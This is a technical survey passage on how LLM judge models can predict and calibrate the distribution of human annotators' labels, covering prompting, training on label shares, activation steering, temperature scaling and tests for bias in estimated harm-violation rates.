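The published version of *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni et al., 2026) compares stated percentages with repeated votes. It covers three related tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying the emotions in a post, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The emotion task is split into three yes-or-no questions, each counted as a separate dataset, for five datasets in all. The prompts included the guidelines from the original datasets and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

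The study uses two measures. Variance correlation is the correlation across items between p(1 − p) for the annotators and q(1 − q) for the model. It is high when the model's q is closest to 0.5 on the items that divide people most. It ignores direction, so a q of 0.8 counts as a perfect match for a p of 0.2. Distributional alignment is the average absolute difference between q and p, so it does detect that error. But a model can score well on it by being accurate on the many clear items, even if it doesn't identify the divided ones.

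Ni and colleagues computed both measures on 1,000 random items per dataset. They also computed the average difference on 200 items per dataset where at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

Asking the judge model to state percentages did better on variance correlation than taking the share of ten repeated votes in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. On the average difference, stated percentages did better in 92.5% of comparisons for random items and 98.3% for items that divided annotators. Repeated votes predicted the majority label better.

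Part of this gap arises because the prompt in the voting condition asked for the label people would most likely choose. A model that could predict the 60/40 split on the scam response exactly should still answer "harmful" all ten times, which gives a q of 1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for asking about the share directly, but weaker evidence against sampling in general.

Even the better method was not very accurate. The highest variance correlation for any prompted model was 0.46 on hate speech and 0.23 on chatbot preferences. On the divided items, q differed from p by an average of 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and prompting method. Always predicting 0.5 would have been more accurate on average, because the researchers chose only items where p was within 0.17 of 0.5.

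Some models learn to reason through verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and the model receives a reward if the answer is correct. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models of this kind, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with conventional models built on the same base models. Their main finding was that the reasoning models had the smaller average difference on the divided items in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped.

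On the random items, the reasoning models did better in 62% of comparisons on the average difference but in 40% on variance correlation. Most responses in a harm evaluation are clear, so a reasoning model might still estimate an overall violation rate reasonably well. Its predictions would be least reliable on the ambiguous responses, where a distribution is most useful.

Written reasoning does not seem harmful in itself. When the researchers asked the conventional models to reason before stating a percentage, both measures improved in about two-thirds of comparisons. On chatbot preferences that divided annotators, the average difference fell from 0.27 to 0.20. This is compatible with the collapse Wang and colleagues observed, because they read the distribution from token probabilities. After reasoning about both sides, a model can still write "60%", even if the same reasoning would have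 pushed its label probabilities close to 0 or 1.

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read the outputs for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and a conventional model, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guideline and assumed that all annotators would apply it the same way, whereas V3's reasoning considered people with different backgrounds. This resembles the drift towards a standard that Amin and colleagues describe. But 40 items is a small sample and the R1 family dates from early 2025, so evaluators should test newer reasoning models rather than assume they share the problem.

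Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved predictions on hate speech but worsened them on chatbot preferences. Using a larger model improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement.

Human labels helped more consistently. Two small models, fine-tuned on thousands of items that had each been labeled by several people, beat the best prompted models on most of the datasets. The better of the two reached a variance correlation of 0.55 on hate speech but only 0.02 on chatbot preferences, so human labels do not guarantee a good prediction either.

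### Training a judge model on shares or single votes

Judge models usually learn from majority labels, which leave out the disagreement. Training one to predict p requires a different target.

Li and colleagues tried two ways to train a judge model to predict preferences between pairs of responses. The first needs several votes per item and fine-tunes the model to write the share of votes for one response as a number. The second needs only one vote per item and uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model to get higher rewards. The model writes a probability q and receives a reward of 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. If the answer has no readable probability, the reward is 0.

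This reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so its expected value is highest when q equals p. But the model can't learn an item's p from that item alone, so the method works only if the model generalizes from similar items. A model that memorized each vote would learn to write 0 or 1.

Both methods used 50,000 votes. Fine-tuning used 5,000 items with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 items with one vote each. Li and colleagues then tested two small open models on 1,000 new items with ten votes each. The errors below are the mean squared difference between q and the share of those ten votes.

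| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Stated probability after written reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Share of 10 repeated votes | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Share of 30 repeated votes | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning on ten-vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
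| Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, simulated all the annotators in this experiment. It cast every vote in both the training and the test data, each time under a randomly chosen persona. The table therefore shows how well a small judge model can learn to predict another model's simulated annotators, not how well it would predict human disagreement.

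With that limitation, reinforcement learning gave the lowest error for both models. Temperature scaling, which only adjusts a finished model's probabilities with a single fitted number, achieved about 80% of the same improvement over the raw token probabilities for Gemma and 70% for Qwen. Unlike temperature scaling, reinforcement learning also improved the verdicts, raising Gemma's agreement with the majority of Gemini's votes from 81% to 87%. The remaining error was large, since a mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.28.

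Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on many items with one vote each than on fewer items with ten votes each. They attribute the result to the greater variety of items. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the training method and the number of items, so it cannot separate their effects. Evaluators still need several labels per response on a test set to see how far q is from p on individual responses.

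One test did use human labels, on 1,000 items from the PandaLM dataset, each annotated by three people. Gemma trained with the Brier reward matched the majority label 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This suggests that the training carried over to human preferences to some extent, but the test covered only the model's verdicts, not its predicted shares. It also left out Gemma before training, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

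### Training on human distributions

Chen and colleagues trained judge models on human labels. Their main loss is the KL divergence between the distribution of annotators' labels and the model's label probabilities. They add a smaller cross-entropy term, which rewards probability on the majority label and is meant to keep training stable.

Because a handful of labels gives only a rough estimate of p, the training procedure also perturbs the target. Before each update, it searches a small region around the observed label shares for the distribution that the model currently fits worst, then trains the model on that distribution. This is meant to keep the model from fitting the quirks of a particular group of annotators.

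Chen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: two for natural language inference, one of news summary ratings and one of preferences between chatbots. On MNLI, an inference dataset with five annotators per item, the divergence for Qwen2.5-7B was 1.77 before training. It fell to 0.74 after training on majority labels and to 0.23 with the full method. Accuracy against the majority label was 89% after either kind of training, so an evaluator who checked only majority labels would have seen no difference.

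The gains were smaller on summaries that annotators rated from 1 to 5. Majority-label training reduced the divergence from 4.94 to 0.74, and the full method reduced it to 0.52. Removing the perturbation step raised the divergence from 0.52 to 0.64 on the summaries, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 on MNLI.

The majority-label term makes violation rates less accurate. The best results came from weighting the divergence at about 0.8 and the majority label at 0.2. With those weights, and ignoring the perturbation, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.8 times the annotators' share plus 0.2 times the majority label. For the scam response, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, so a perfectly trained model would overstate p by 0.08.

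In the hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 responses, the same pull would lower the ambiguous group's q from 0.40 to 0.32 and the estimated violation rate from 18.4% to 16.7%. The term may be worth using to stabilize training, but an evaluator estimating a rate should check whether it has biased the estimate.

### Adjusting a frozen judge model

Retraining changes the judge model, which may be costly or undesirable when the same model has other uses. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and changes its internal activity while it grades. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. The method adds a correction to the hidden state at one layer, runs the remaining layers as usual, and reads the label probabilities at the end.

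Lyu and colleagues first tested whether such a correction could work. For each test item, they used the human ratings to calculate a small change in the hidden state that would make the output match them. With Qwen2.5-7B, these changes reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the annotators' from 0.565 to 0.179. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83 on the scale they use. When they restricted the changes to combinations of only eight directions, the distance still fell to 0.241.

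That calculation requires the human ratings in advance, so it shows only that a suitable correction exists. A usable method has to predict the correction for items without ratings. To do this, a small linear model takes the hidden state and the judge model's original label scores, and outputs how far to move along each of a few learned directions. It is trained on individual annotators' ratings using proper scoring rules.

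The researchers tested this on 14 benchmarks covering the quality of summaries and conversations, helpfulness, code preferences, language inference, sentiment and moral judgments of everyday situations. None of them consists of harm labels for model responses. These are the average distances for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Unmodified judge model | 0.565 |
| Best correction of the output probabilities | 0.377 |
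| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning with the method of Chen and colleagues | 0.338 |

Steering beat every output correction on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Across four judge models, it had a lower distance than the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though the researchers picked that correction separately for each benchmark after seeing the test results. Steering's advantage is consistent but modest, because correcting the output probabilities alone achieved almost 90% of steering's improvement.

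Steering also performed nearly as well as fine-tuning while training about 115,000 parameters instead of 10.1 million. It improved the ranking of items, raising the correlation between the judge model's average rating and the annotators' average from 0.449 to 0.579.

The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which rules out judge models available only through a provider's interface. It also needs human ratings for each criterion, and in preliminary experiments a correction learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others. A harm evaluator would probably have to collect new labels and retrain the correction after a substantial change to the rubric. Steering also made some accurate predictions worse, so clear refusals may have lost their low q even if the average distance fell.

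## Correcting a judge's probabilities after training

Evaluators can also leave the judge model unchanged and correct only the probabilities it outputs. They fit a formula once, on responses that people have labelled, and use it to turn each q into a new one. This does not require access to the model's weights. Fitting the formula to majority labels, the usual choice, makes the corrected probabilities too extreme. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks: image classification, language inference and rating the severity of abusive comments.

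### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling. A model computes a score for each label, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit z by the same positive number T:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

For a yes-or-no label, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the judge's predicted probability q, ln(q / (1 − q)), by T, so an evaluator who has only q can still use it. A T above 1 moves predictions towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, for example, a q of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a q of 0.999 becomes 0.97. The arithmetic is the same as for the sampling temperature, but here the evaluator chooses T to fit human labels, usually by minimizing the average logarithmic score.

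Temperature scaling with a single T corrects overconfidence, but not a judge model that favors the wrong label. It keeps the responses in the same order by q and each q on the same side of 0.5. If the judge model gives the scam response a q of 0.2, no temperature will raise it to 0.6.

### Why majority labels give overconfident probabilities

Take the invented evaluation of 1,000 responses again. Suppose the judge model always sides with most annotators but is far too confident:

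| Responses | Share p | Original q | q after fitting T to the annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 refusals | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| 200 ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 100 plain violations | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Average | 18.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% |

Fitting T to the annotators' shares gives 2.18 and brings the estimated violation rate close to the true one. Fitting it to majority labels gives no usable value, because the judge model favors the majority label in all three groups. Lowering T therefore always improves the fit, and the predictions approach 0, 0 and 1. The estimated rate falls to 10.0%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 12.1%.

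Real judge models sometimes pick the minority label, and those errors keep T from falling to zero. But the corrected probability still estimates the chance that the judge model picked the majority label, not the share of annotators who chose that label. For a response that reliably splits annotators 60/40, the corrected probability can be close to 1 even though only 60% of annotators chose the majority label.

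Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the effect in a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points. Annotators agree on every point in the outer two clusters and split 70/30 on every point in the middle one, so all the middle points have the same majority label. The researchers trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then fitted a temperature to majority labels as well.

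Calibration error here is the average gap between the predicted probability of the most likely label and how often that label was correct, with predictions grouped by that probability. The correction reduced the error from 3.25% to 1.11% against majority labels, which would look like a clear success to an evaluator who had only those labels. But the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the correction made the predictions more extreme, and the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

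Tao and colleagues also prove that fitting to majority labels makes the temperature T too low if the model already gives the majority label a higher probability than the share of annotators who chose it. In that case, fitting to majority labels pulls T down on divided items, while fitting to the annotators' shares pulls it up.

It seems unusual for a correction to make matters worse, as it did on the artificial dataset. On the real datasets in the same paper, temperatures fitted to majority labels were above 1 and reduced the error against annotators' labels, but not by enough. For one image classifier, the fitted temperature was 2.03 using majority labels and 3.18 using the share of annotators who chose each label. The remaining error was largest on the items that people disagreed about most.

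### Fitting to the annotators' labels instead

The simplest remedy is to keep the formula but, for each item, average −ln q over all the annotators' labels instead of using −ln q for the majority label alone. For the scam response, the loss becomes −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6.

Tao and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 for each of 3,113 language inference items. They fitted the corrections on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. The models were conventional classifiers, not judge models. The table gives the calibration error against annotators' labels, in percent.

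| Correction | Photographs, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ViT-B/16 | Inference, RoBERTa-Large | Inference, DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Full linear map, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, annotators' shares | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature, one random label per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
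| Full linear map, annotators' shares | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

The full linear map multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each label before converting the result to probabilities. With ten labels, it has 110 adjustable numbers, while a single temperature has one. The extra flexibility made the calibration error slightly worse when the map was fitted to majority labels, but gave a small further gain over a single temperature when it was fitted to the annotators' shares. The labels used for fitting therefore mattered much more than the formula.

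Calibration error can overstate the gains for individual items. For RoBERTa-Large on the inference data, changing the target cut the calibration error by more than two-thirds but lowered the Brier score only from 0.537 to 0.520. The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap of 0.10 adds only 0.01. Temperature scaling also adds no information about which items people disagree on.

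One random label per item worked about as well as the full distribution, within 0.6 percentage points in all eight combinations of dataset and model that the paper tested. A single label gives very little information about how annotators would split on that item, but at this stage the evaluator is using thousands of items to estimate one number, T, rather than estimating p for each item.

A random annotator labels the scam response "harmful" 60% of the time, so the expected loss from one label equals the loss from the full label shares. Individual labels are noisy, but the noise averages out over the dataset. For ResNet-50, the fitted temperature was 3.17 with one label per image, varying by about 0.04 between runs, and 3.18 with the full distribution. Majority voting also gives one label per item, but its error on a divided item is always towards the majority's answer. Adding more majority-labelled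 items did not reduce the error in the paper's tests.

The evaluator does have to choose the annotator at random for each response, or the correction will reflect one reviewer's habits.

Spreading labels over more responses is also more efficient when new responses are easy to collect. With the invented mix of refusals, ambiguous responses and violations, labeling 500 randomly drawn responses five times each gives an estimate of the average p with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Labeling 2,500 responses once each reduces that to 0.8 points.

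### How many labelled responses a correction needs

On the photographs, Tao and colleagues got stable results from about 250 labelled items. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested simple rescaling of judge models' scores and found that with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, the 95% interval for the benefit included zero. Including the same items as examples in the judge model's prompt helped more.

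Harm evaluations may need many more responses than either figure. If a model violates the rubric 1% of the time, 250 random responses will contain two or three violations, too few to fit the correction at the upper end of the scale. The evaluator can include more of the responses the judge model flags, but then has to weight them back to their normal frequency, or the correction will be fitted as if violations were common.

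Evaluators who have only majority labels can partly compensate by softening them. Tao and colleagues take a small share of the target probability, ε, from the majority label and spread it evenly over all the labels. They set ε to the average probability that the uncorrected model assigns to labels other than the majority label. This reduced the error to 1.57% for ResNet-50 and 4.16% for RoBERTa-Large, nearly as good as using the annotators' shares.

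The method assumes that the model's uncertainty is about as large as the annotators' disagreement, which may not be true. A judge model that always picked the majority label with near-total confidence would give an ε close to zero, however divided the annotators were. In a test on skin images with simulated annotators, the method reduced one model's error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while using the annotators' actual label shares reduced it to 7.1%. In a separate comparison, guessing a fixed ε of 0.1 raised ResNet-50's error from 3.9% to 7.4%.

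### When one temperature is not enough

In the invented evaluation, fitting T to the annotators' shares gave an estimated violation rate of 17.8%, close to the true 18.4%, but only because errors in different groups offset each other. The corrected q is too high for refusals and plain violations and too low for ambiguous responses. If the evaluator applied the same correction to a safer model with 980 refusals and 20 ambiguous responses, the estimate would be 4.5%, while the true rate is 2.8%.

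A slightly more flexible correction multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, the intercept. Fitting the intercept with the logarithmic score and no penalty on its size makes the average q match the average label on the calibration set. The estimate for the first model would become exactly 18.4%. The estimate for the safer model would still be 4.5%, because the intercept guarantees the right average only for the mix of responses in the calibration set.

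For a yes-or-no label, the full linear map amounts to

new log-odds = a ln q + c ln(1 − q) + b,

where temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T, c = −1/T and b = 0. Three adjustable numbers are enough to match all three groups in the invented example. Real responses do not fall into three uniform groups, so an evaluator comparing several models should still check the correction on each of them.

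Lyu and colleagues tested these corrections on actual judge models, using the same 14 benchmarks they used for steering. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the annotators' distribution and Qwen2.5-7B's corrected distribution. The second column of figures is for the factual consistency of news summaries, where about 85% of the experts' ratings were the top mark.

| Correction | Average of 14 benchmarks | Summary consistency | ChaosNLI |
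|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.772 | 0.371 |
| Temperature fitted to annotators' shares | 0.476 | 0.622 | 0.220 |
| Lookup by verdict | 0.393 | 0.214 | 0.253 |
| Full linear map fitted to annotators' labels | 0.377 | 0.209 | 0.214 |

On ChaosNLI, a single temperature accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On summary consistency, it left most of the gap, while the linear map closed it. This is probably because the judge model's ratings differed from the experts' in level as well as in confidence, and a temperature can correct only confidence. In harm evaluations, as in the summary benchmark, most labels have the same value, so evaluators should at least try a correction with an intercept.

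The lookup is the simplest correction in the table. It ignores the judge model's probabilities and assigns each response the average distribution of human labels for responses with the same verdict. If annotators label 85% of the flagged responses "harmful" and 4% of the others, every response gets a q of either 0.85 or 0.04. The lookup's strong result suggests that much of the benefit of output corrections comes from learning how often annotators agree with each verdict. A lookup works for judge models that return no probabilities, but it gives the scam response the same q as explicit instructions for a weapon if the judge model flags both.

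More elaborate corrections have not shown a clear advantage. In 2026, Steindl and colleagues proposed NAPHA, which sorts items into three groups by how uncertain the judge model is and trains a separate small neural network to correct each group. Lyu and colleagues built a version from the published description. Its average distance was 0.449, or 0.396 when the networks received the logarithms of the probabilities, and both are worse than the linear map. However, this version used token probabilities, whereas Steindl and colleagues used probabilities that the judge model stated in words, so the comparison does not show how well the original method works.

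When a rubric has ordered levels, the evaluator can also correct the scores themselves. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, do this by matching percentiles. If 80% of the judge model's scores fall below one value and 80% of the human scores fall below another, the method maps the first value to the second. They report that this reproduced the distribution of human scores better than corrections fitted point by point. But the method matches scores across a whole set of responses, not the annotators' disagreement about each one. Even a judge model that scored responses at random could match the human distribution after this correction, while giving high scores to the wrong responses.

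*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead uses a statistical model of how human and judge-model ratings differ. This method works even when the judge model is available only through a provider's interface. The evaluator can include features of the responses that might explain the differences, such as the order of two answers, and test which ones matter. The corrections improved predictions of human ratings even without such features.

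### Correcting severity grades for abusive comments

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of these steps on harmful text. It studies Instagram comments that five crowd workers each labelled as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, following a rubric with an example for each severity level. The main experiments use 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level received more labels than any other. All five workers chose the same severity for only 4.1% of these comments.

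That figure is low partly because of how the researchers selected the comments. Most of the 106,618 comments in their full collection are not cyberbullying, an easy judgment on which workers largely agree. The researchers also dropped the "not cyberbullying" labels before computing the annotators' shares. The study is therefore about how people grade the severity of text that most of them already consider abusive. A harm evaluation usually starts with whether a response is harmful at all, and it has many more clear cases.

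The researchers trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on the majority labels, giving it each comment and the five before it. They then corrected its probabilities in stages, testing on Instagram threads the model had not seen. The Brier score here is summed over the three severity levels.

| Stage | Brier score | Share of the closable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
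| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Linear map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Linear map fitted to annotators' shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on annotators' shares, then the same map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Sampling-noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

The sampling-noise floor is the score a perfect prediction would get, given that only five people labelled each comment. A model that uses only the text may be unable to reach it, so the percentages probably understate how much of the achievable improvement each stage provides. The order of the stages does not depend on the floor.

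Because the original model was overconfident, half the gap closed without any information about disagreement. This is consistent with the warning about majority labels, which can correct the worst of the overconfidence but leave some, as they did on the photographs and inference items. The linear map, with 12 adjustable numbers for three severity levels, improved further when the researchers fitted it to the share of annotators who chose each level.

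A single temperature fitted to the annotators' shares scored 0.161. Switching from majority labels to shares lowered the score by about 0.02 with either formula, and switching from a temperature to the linear map lowered it by about the same amount with either kind of label. A small neural network with roughly a thousand parameters scored 0.143, so extra flexibility beyond the linear map helped very little. A lookup by verdict scored 0.154, which again shows that much of the gain comes from knowing the typical split behind each verdict.

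Bisharat and colleagues also confirmed that the correction needs only one label per comment. The map reached a Brier score of 0.146 whether they fitted it to one label per comment or to all five. As with the photographs, one label was enough because they were estimating only 12 numbers from thousands of comments.

Retraining on the annotators' shares added only a small gain to the map's, but the gain appeared with all five random seeds the researchers tried. Before the map was applied, retraining made a much larger difference, lowering the Brier score from 0.294 for the version trained on majority labels to 0.155 for the version trained on shares. The two versions had similar accuracy against majority labels, with macro-F1 scores (an average that weights the three severity levels equally) of 0.685 and 0.696, respectively.

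The results most relevant to judge models come from two language models that graded the comments using only the rubric. The same kind of map brought the open model Qwen3.6-27B from 0.342 to 0.149, nearly matching the model that the researchers had trained on these comments, and brought GPT-4o-mini to 0.160. Before correction, GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was 0.96, even though annotators rarely agreed on the comments.

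For GPT-4o-mini, the provider returned only the 15 most likely tokens, and for 97% of comments at least one severity level was missing from that list. The researchers treated the missing probabilities as zero. The map uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is infinite, so an evaluator has to replace each zero with a small positive value before applying the map. A logarithmic score may then depend more on the chosen value than on the judge model.

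### Results on irony and conversational abuse

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on EPIC, where annotators marked short texts as ironic or not, and ConvAbuse, where they rated abuse directed at conversational systems on a five-level scale. The figures are percentages of the closable gap, and each dataset has its own sampling-noise floor.

| Dataset | Temperature | Linear map fitted to annotators' shares | Training on annotators' shares |
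|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram severity | 50 | 67 | 70 |
| EPIC irony | 63 | 63 | 67 |
| ConvAbuse | 27 | 22 | 32 |

The linear map did no better than temperature scaling on the two new datasets, and on ConvAbuse it did slightly worse. With five levels the map has 30 adjustable numbers, so overfitting may be part of the reason. Temperature scaling gave the largest improvement of any step on all three datasets, but on ConvAbuse it closed only about a quarter of the gap, and more than two-thirds of the gap remained after all the steps. Evaluators should compare temperature scaling with a linear map on labelled responses held out from fitting, rather than assume that the more flexible correction is better.

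### Where corrected probabilities still fail

On the Instagram comments, predictions were worst where all five annotators agreed. The Brier score was 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split three to two. A model would score 0.33 by giving the unanimous level a probability of only 0.53 to 0.59. Hedged predictions were usually right because almost every comment in this dataset divided people. A harm evaluation has many more unanimous responses, so a correction fitted on a dataset like this one would set q far too high for flat refusals. Evaluators need to fit the correction on the mix of responses they grade.

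Training on annotators' shares also did not improve predictions for the most serious comments. On the 487 comments that most annotators called severe, the model trained on majority labels had a slightly lower Brier score once the map was applied to both models, though only in six of ten test splits. Annotators also disagreed about these comments in a different way. When the majority chose mild, 96% of dissenting labels were moderate, one level away, but when the majority chose severe, 27% were mild. Some severe comments are threats that everybody recognises, while others look harmless to a minority of annotators, and 487 examples may be too few for a model to learn the difference.

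A single corrected probability also cannot match two groups that disagree. In EPIC, men and women called texts ironic at similar rates, 32% and 30%, but their majority labels differed on 26% of texts. The linear map lowered the Brier score from 0.283 to 0.212 against men's labels and from 0.318 to 0.249 against women's. Training on shares lowered both a little further, to 0.205 and 0.244. The gap between the two groups' scores stayed at almost 0.04. Part of it may come from sampling noise, since the lowest achievable Brier score is higher for a group with fewer labels per text.

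The corrected models were also poor at identifying which comments would divide annotators. Bisharat and colleagues ranked comments by the uncertainty of the model's prediction. A contested comment ranked above a clear one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and calibration left this at chance level. For a yes-or-no label, temperature scaling cannot help, because dividing all the log-odds by the same number does not change the ranking by uncertainty.

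This test was hard because about three-quarters of the comments were contested, and five labels give only a rough measure of disagreement. A judge's uncertainty may be more informative in harm evaluations, where flat refusals are easy to tell apart from partial help. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's jailbreak grader matched its human annotator much less often on responses where its own repeated judgments split. But a corrected average does not show that a judge model can find the ambiguous responses, so evaluators have to test that separately.

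An obvious use for predicted disagreement is deferral, in which the model handles most comments and sends the rest to human moderators. Bisharat and colleagues compared several ways to choose which comments to send, measuring accuracy against majority labels on those the model kept. When moderators took 30% of the comments, sending the ones the model was least confident about gave 77.0% accuracy. Choosing by the annotators' actual disagreement, which no real system would know in advance, gave 75.0%. Combining the two gave 77.2%, a gain over confidence alone that was within the margin of error.

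The combination looked better when moderators took half the comments, at 82.8% against 79.7%. However, the most divided comments also have the least reliable majority labels, so removing them makes the remaining test easier. Moderators may still find it useful to know that people disagree about a comment, but the study did not test whether showing them the distribution improves their decisions.

Disagreement is a weak guide to deferral partly because a prediction near 0.5 can mean either that the annotators are evenly divided or that the judge model is unable to predict their labels. More labels can correct a poor prediction, but they only confirm an even split. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the two sources of uncertainty by using the evaluator's existing labels to estimate how far to trust the judge model on each item. On ChaosNLI, choosing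 items for extra labels by the judge model's share of the uncertainty made better use of the labelling budget than choosing by total uncertainty, but no better use than a simpler rule based on counts.

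## Testing the predicted distribution for bias

An evaluator who has corrected a judge model's probabilities still has to check them against people's labels on new responses. How strict the check should be depends on whether the evaluator needs a violation rate or accurate predictions for individual responses. One label per response is enough to test the rate, but testing individual predictions takes at least two labels per response.

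### Four claims about q

"The predictions are unbiased" can mean any of four things, each stricter than the one before.

| Claim | What must hold | A prediction that passes but fails the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | q and p have the same average over all responses | Correct values of q, shuffled among the responses |
| Right at each predicted probability | Among responses given the same q, p averages q | The overall violation rate for every response |
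| Right within each group | The same holds inside every harm category, evaluated model and language | For every response, the rate for its combination of category, model and language |
| Right on each response | q equals p every time | None |

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to show that a forecast keeps the right average even if someone randomly shuffles its predictions among products. In the invented evaluation of 1,000 responses, shuffled predictions would still average 18.4%. But the second claim would be false, because the responses with a q of 0.90 would have an average p of only 0.184.

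Predicting 0.184 for every response also satisfies the second claim, because 18.4% of all labels are "harmful", but it gives the evaluator no information about individual responses.

Testing the third claim reveals some of these failures. Suppose that 100 of the ambiguous responses are in English and have a p of 0.30, and the other 100 are in Spanish and have a p of 0.50. A judge model that predicts 0.40 for all of them is calibrated, but it overstates harm in English and understates it in Spanish. The evaluator will notice this only by testing the two languages separately.

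Even within a group, calibrated predictions can be far from p. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains why using coins. A model may predict a 50% chance of heads because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Likewise, if q is 0.5 for each of 100 responses, annotators may be evenly split on every response, or they may unanimously label 50 harmful and the other 50 harmless. With one label per response, the evaluator would see about 50 "harmful" labels in both cases.

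### Choosing responses and annotators

Before collecting any labels, the evaluator has to decide whose judgments q should predict. For example, the same q can be unbiased for red-team staff trained on the rubric but biased for adults who have read it once.

The test also cannot show whether the annotators are right. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), the target is instead a hidden true label, which each annotator gets wrong at fixed rates. Labelling more items, averaging the labels or taking a majority vote does not generally remove the bias these errors cause. For example, if 10% of responses are truly harmful, and annotators miss 20% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, then 12.5% of the labels will be "harmful", and a judge model that correctly estimated 10% would look 2.5 percentage points too low.

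The evaluator then draws responses at random from the evaluation. The evaluator can sample some kinds of response more heavily if they are weighted back to their normal frequency. The sample should not be limited to responses that the judge model flagged, because that would leave out every violation the model missed.

Annotators should also be assigned to responses at random. If an annotator who is stricter than the others labels all the biology responses, the judge model will appear to understate harm in biology. Annotators should not see q, since it may influence their labels in close cases.

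The labels must also stay out of training and calibration. A correction with an intercept would show no overall bias on the data used to fit it, however poor the predictions were. Responses used as worked examples in the evaluator's prompt are also unsuitable. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, separated both items and people in one experiment on language inference. The model learned from 80 of each item's 100 annotators, and the test compared its predictions on other items with labels from the remaining 20.

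### The residual test

A held-out annotator's label, y, is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "not harmful". The residual is y − q. If q is 0.5, the residual is either 0.5 or −0.5, which gives very little information about that response. But its expected value is p − q, so the average residual over randomly drawn responses estimates the bias with its sign reversed. For the judge model that predicts 0.50 for the ambiguous group in the invented evaluation, the expected average residual is −0.02 overall and −0.10 within that group.

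The evaluator computes this average for all responses, then for bands of q, then for each harm category, evaluated model and language. A confidence interval that excludes zero is evidence of bias. To test calibration within a group, as the third claim requires, the evaluator must also split the group into bands of q, which takes far more labels.

In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) warn that measures of calibration error are sensitive to how the evaluator draws the bands. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide band, and a narrow band may contain too few labels to detect bias. Most responses in a harm evaluation have a q near zero, so ten bands of equal width would put most of the data in the first. It is better to fix the boundaries in advance, using q alone, and to place more of them at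 the low end.

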